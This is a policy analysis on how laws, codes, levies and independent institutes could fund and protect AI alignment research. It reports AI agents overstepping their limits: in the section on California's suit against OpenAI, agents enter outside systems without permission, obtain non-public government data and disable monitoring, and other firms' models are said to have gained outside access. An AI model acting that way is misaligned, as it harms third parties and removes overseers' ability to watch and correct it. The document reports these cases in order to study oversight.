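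Illinois is the only one of the three states to require yearly independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The auditors must know about frontier-model safety and have no financial conflicts, and companies must publish a redacted version of each report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditors will assess the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the act. They could check a compute reserve if the company had put one in its framework, but otherwise they would have little reason to look at the research budget.

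The table draws on California's statute, the three law firms' summaries and a timeline from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
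| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

Suppose an alignment researcher in California learns that managers have secretly halved her project's compute, and she wants to warn somebody. SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). That probably includes somebody who tests current models for signs of deception, but it might not include somebody who studies how to supervise systems that don't exist yet.

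Her information must also reveal either a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Information that a project lost half its chips reveals neither, unless the company had promised the chips in its framework.

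She would also be protected only if she made the disclosure to the attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Disclosures to journalists and outside evaluators are not covered. These provisions would therefore probably not protect the kind of contact with an outside researcher that preceded OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026.

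For an employee who meets all these conditions, the protection is strong. If she shows that her disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous reporting process, send monthly updates to those who use it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. This gives some safety staff a route to the board that does not depend on their managers. California's statute contains the same monthly and quarterly duties as a similar process in Illinois, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists the Illinois process as an advance on California's approach.

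### Europe's duty to provide resources

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to protecting research. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

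In the code's eighth commitment on safety and security, companies agree to define who is responsible for managing "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, and to give those people appropriate staff, money, access to information and computing power. None of the three state laws requires a company to give its safety staff computing power.

However, the code doesn't say how much is "appropriate", and the resources are for people who manage the risks of a company's models. A team that tests the next release for hacking ability clearly qualifies, but a team working on oversight of future systems would have to connect its research to one of the code's systemic risks, most plausibly loss of control. The preamble encourages companies to advance the state of the art in safety, but the commitments don't require them to fund any particular research.

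A persistent regulator could still use the duty. The European Commission could ask a company how many chips its safety staff received, which models those chips could run, and why managers thought this was enough. A company that gave its safety teams the oldest cluster would struggle to explain why that was enough. For breaches of the AI Act itself, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual sales, 3 percent is $1.2 billion, far more than the maximum for a single violation under any of the state laws.

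### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and assign oversight to an independent board committee.

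Monitoring a model's alignment means finding out how it behaves, which a company could do thoroughly without paying anyone to study how to align future models. The voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to President Biden in July 2023 included a general promise to advance AI safety research, but the accord's four layers contain no such promise.

The accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. The companies may choose different auditors and testing methods, though they agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the accord was "no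 substitute for hard law" because companies now released new generations of models within weeks of each other.

The state laws are vulnerable to a change in federal policy. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress wrote the accord into law and overrode the state laws, companies might keep their auditors but no longer have to follow their own published frameworks.

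### OpenAI's second framework

A company that faces fines for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework when SB 53 passed. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy California's law and the European code. Not For Private Gain calls the new document "watered-down" and lists four differences.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
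|---|---|---|
| Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research | OpenAI stops developing the model further | No such commitment |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | No such role |
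| Models used inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

Not For Private Gain says OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the newer framework. The group doubts that OpenAI is still committed to the promises it left out of that framework.

Some of the gap could be ordinary legal caution. Lawyers often advise a company to put in a legally binding document only what it can prove it did every time, and to keep its more ambitious aims elsewhere. OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the Preparedness Framework, and it paused some work on its Astra model as the model approached the Critical level. SB 53 may also give the older document some legal force. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could be liable if it told the public it was following the Preparedness Framework when it wasn't.

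Companies would probably leave a promise of compute for alignment research out of their frameworks, as OpenAI did with other commitments. An executive willing to announce 5 percent in a blog post might remove the number from a framework after learning that the company could be fined for missing it. Legislators could avoid this by specifying what a framework must contain. For example, they could require every company to state the share of compute it intends to give long-horizon alignment research, even if the share is zero.

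### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older and broader laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its models' attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one of them under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He cites the attack on Hugging Face and non-public data that OpenAI's models obtained from Australian government websites in June.

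The other claim is public nuisance, which is conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California has to persuade the court to weigh a public danger that has mostly not yet caused harm. It argues that the potential damage to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it return money or property gained through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, or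 about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The total could be much higher if the court counted a separate violation for every misleading statement or every person who relied on one. Even then, the court orders would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to target one company for a problem that all the major AI developers had found, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. He said OpenAI had taken extensive and transparent steps since the attack, including strengthening safeguards and publishing independent reports. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained access to outside systems, so OpenAI has a point about the industry. But that would not excuse OpenAI if its own testing was unlawful, which no court has yet decided.

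The changes Bonta seeks concern the safety of current tests, and OpenAI might even reassign alignment researchers to make them. The suit could also make companies more cautious about publishing research. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both are relevant, because a company that knows its models are hard to supervise has less excuse for testing them carelessly. But lawyers at other companies could now reasonably advise keeping such findings private.

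Legislators could stop courts from using published safety research to establish liability. The exemption would have to exclude disclosures of actual incidents, or a company could protect itself from a lawsuit by publishing a paper about its own misconduct.

### A fixed share for safety

A spending mandate would directly support research. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues, Science, 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, comparable to their spending on making AI more capable. It estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. Its list of unsolved problems includes interpretability and the oversight of more capable systems, so much of the money could support long-horizon alignment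 research.

The proposal was an appeal, but a legislature could write it into law. A third of Anthropic's estimated spending on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would be about $2 billion, while its safety compute for those months is roughly estimated at $350 million. A company that had to increase safety spending almost sixfold at once couldn't hire and train researchers fast enough and would waste some of the money, so a mandate that rose over several years would work better.

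Companies could evade a mandate by defining safety broadly, and the term "ethical use" would make that easy. They could also shrink the budget the percentage applies to. Suppose a company has a $9 billion research budget and must spend a third of it on safety. If it reclassifies $3 billion of model training as a cost of serving customers, its required safety spending falls from $3 billion to $2 billion. A percentage of all compute would be harder to manipulate this way, since moving a job between accounts doesn't change how many chips it uses.

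The great advantage of a mandate is that it keeps the researchers inside the company with its unreleased models. It also gives politicians little say over individual projects, though a government hostile to some field could leave that field out of the legal definition of safety. The main weakness is that the same managers still assign the work. They could spend the entire third on testing upcoming releases unless the law reserved part of it for research that no planned release needs.

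### Britain's gambling levy

A levy takes control of the money away from the company. For years Britain's gambling regulator required operators to contribute to research, prevention and treatment but set no minimum, and some gave as little as £1 a year. Parliament had authorised a compulsory levy in the Gambling Act 2005, but ministers did not impose one until April 2025.

Operators now pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings, and most online businesses pay the highest rate. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year and assigned half to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research. The research share goes to UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, which awards grants by open competition, so operators have no say in which scientists get the money or what they publish.

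Ministers can change the rates and how the money is divided, so the programme depends on political support. They do not select the projects, though, which makes it harder for them to punish a researcher for an inconvenient result. Operators cannot easily avoid paying, because they need a licence to trade and the regulator can revoke it if they do not pay.

AI developers need no such licence in most places, but New York has created something similar. A large developer will have to file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the oversight office's costs before it can develop, deploy or run a frontier model there, according to PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*, a summary of the bill. The money covers the state's administrative costs, as BillTrack50 also notes, and none of it funds research. Legislators could add a research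 charge to the same bill.

Britain's levy does much less to give researchers access. Gambling researchers need data on how customers bet, but paying the levy doesn't oblige an operator to share any. An alignment researcher funded by a similar levy would have the same problem getting access to unreleased models.

### The Health Effects Institute

The US Environmental Protection Agency and car and engine makers founded the Health Effects Institute in Boston in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions. The agency needed evidence for its rules, and manufacturers did not trust studies that their regulator had paid for. The two sides agreed to split the cost of the institute's main programme roughly equally.

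The institute keeps both sponsors out of its scientific decisions. Its board has no ties to either sponsor, and its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. One committee of scientists chooses studies by open competition. Another committee, which has no part in choosing the studies, reviews the results. The institute publishes the results with the reviewing committee's comments, whether they help or embarrass the sponsors.

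A dispute in the 1990s tested this structure. Two large studies, one led from Harvard and the other using American Cancer Society data, had linked fine-particle pollution to earlier deaths. The environmental agency used them to justify stricter limits, and industry groups demanded the underlying data. Harvard had promised its participants confidentiality, so it gave the data to the institute instead. A team chosen by the institute reanalysed both studies and largely confirmed their findings in 2000, and the participants' records stayed confidential. Vehicle makers had helped pay for research that supported tighter regulation of their own products.

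An AI version could give trusted researchers access to confidential models in the same way. The vehicle makers contribute by agreement, and an AI institute funded like this would probably be less stable because it would have fewer companies to rely on. If three companies split the industry's half equally and one left, the institute would lose a sixth of its budget. The government could also stop paying its half.

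An AI institute that lost a developer's cooperation would lose some of its money and also the means to do much of its research, because it can't buy unreleased models. A vehicle researcher, by contrast, can buy an engine and measure its exhaust without the maker's permission.

### What a 1 percent levy would buy

A compulsory levy could fund an institute without relying on voluntary contributions. Suppose an AI company sells $16 billion of services in six months, about what Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026. A 1 percent levy would raise $160 million. That is more than four times the size of the British-led Alignment Project, and would rent about 8,900 of Nvidia's newest chips for six months at April 2026 prices. But it is less than half of the rough estimate for Anthropic's own safety compute over the same period, so the levy could supplement the company's research but not replace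 it. If legislators copied Britain and gave only a fifth of the money to research, research would get $32 million.

The levy would grow with a company's revenue. Anthropic would have paid $170 million on its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, and OpenAI would have paid $100 million for the same quarter. Both companies reported operating losses, so a levy on profits would have raised nothing from either.

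A levy on sales works less well for Google, which builds Gemini into products that customers also buy for other reasons. If an office subscription costs $20 a month and includes an AI assistant, the company could claim that only $1 of the price is for AI. A charge on the computing power used to train and run large models would avoid this argument, but regulators would have to meter that computing power, including what a company uses abroad.

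Companies might also cut their own alignment research by $160 million and describe the levy as its replacement. Legislators could let them deduct in-house research from what they owe, but that would bring back disputes over what counts as safety. Requiring each company to publish how much compute it uses for safety alongside its levy payment would be simpler, and would at least make a cut visible.

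Political control is a serious risk for any public research fund. AP reported in October 2026 that Trump preferred the term "super intelligence" and had called anyone who did not use it "THE ENEMY!" A scientist whose grant depended on his appointees might hesitate to publish findings that embarrassed the administration. Directors with long, fixed terms would help, as would a rule that sends the levy straight to the institute. Without that rule, the institute could depend on legislators for its money, as CalCompute does. California's SB 53 includes a plan for this public computing cluster, but that part of the law takes effect only if legislators fund it.

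Even a well-funded and independent institute would need access to frontier models, and developers could refuse to sell it. The European Union already requires the largest online platforms to share certain data with researchers whom regulators have vetted. A similar rule for AI could let the institute's researchers work on a developer's premises, as METR's evaluators do at Anthropic, with the institute choosing whom to send and what they study. The rule would have to cover unreleased models and enough modern chips to run them, because a developer could otherwise comply by offering an older model on slow hardware.
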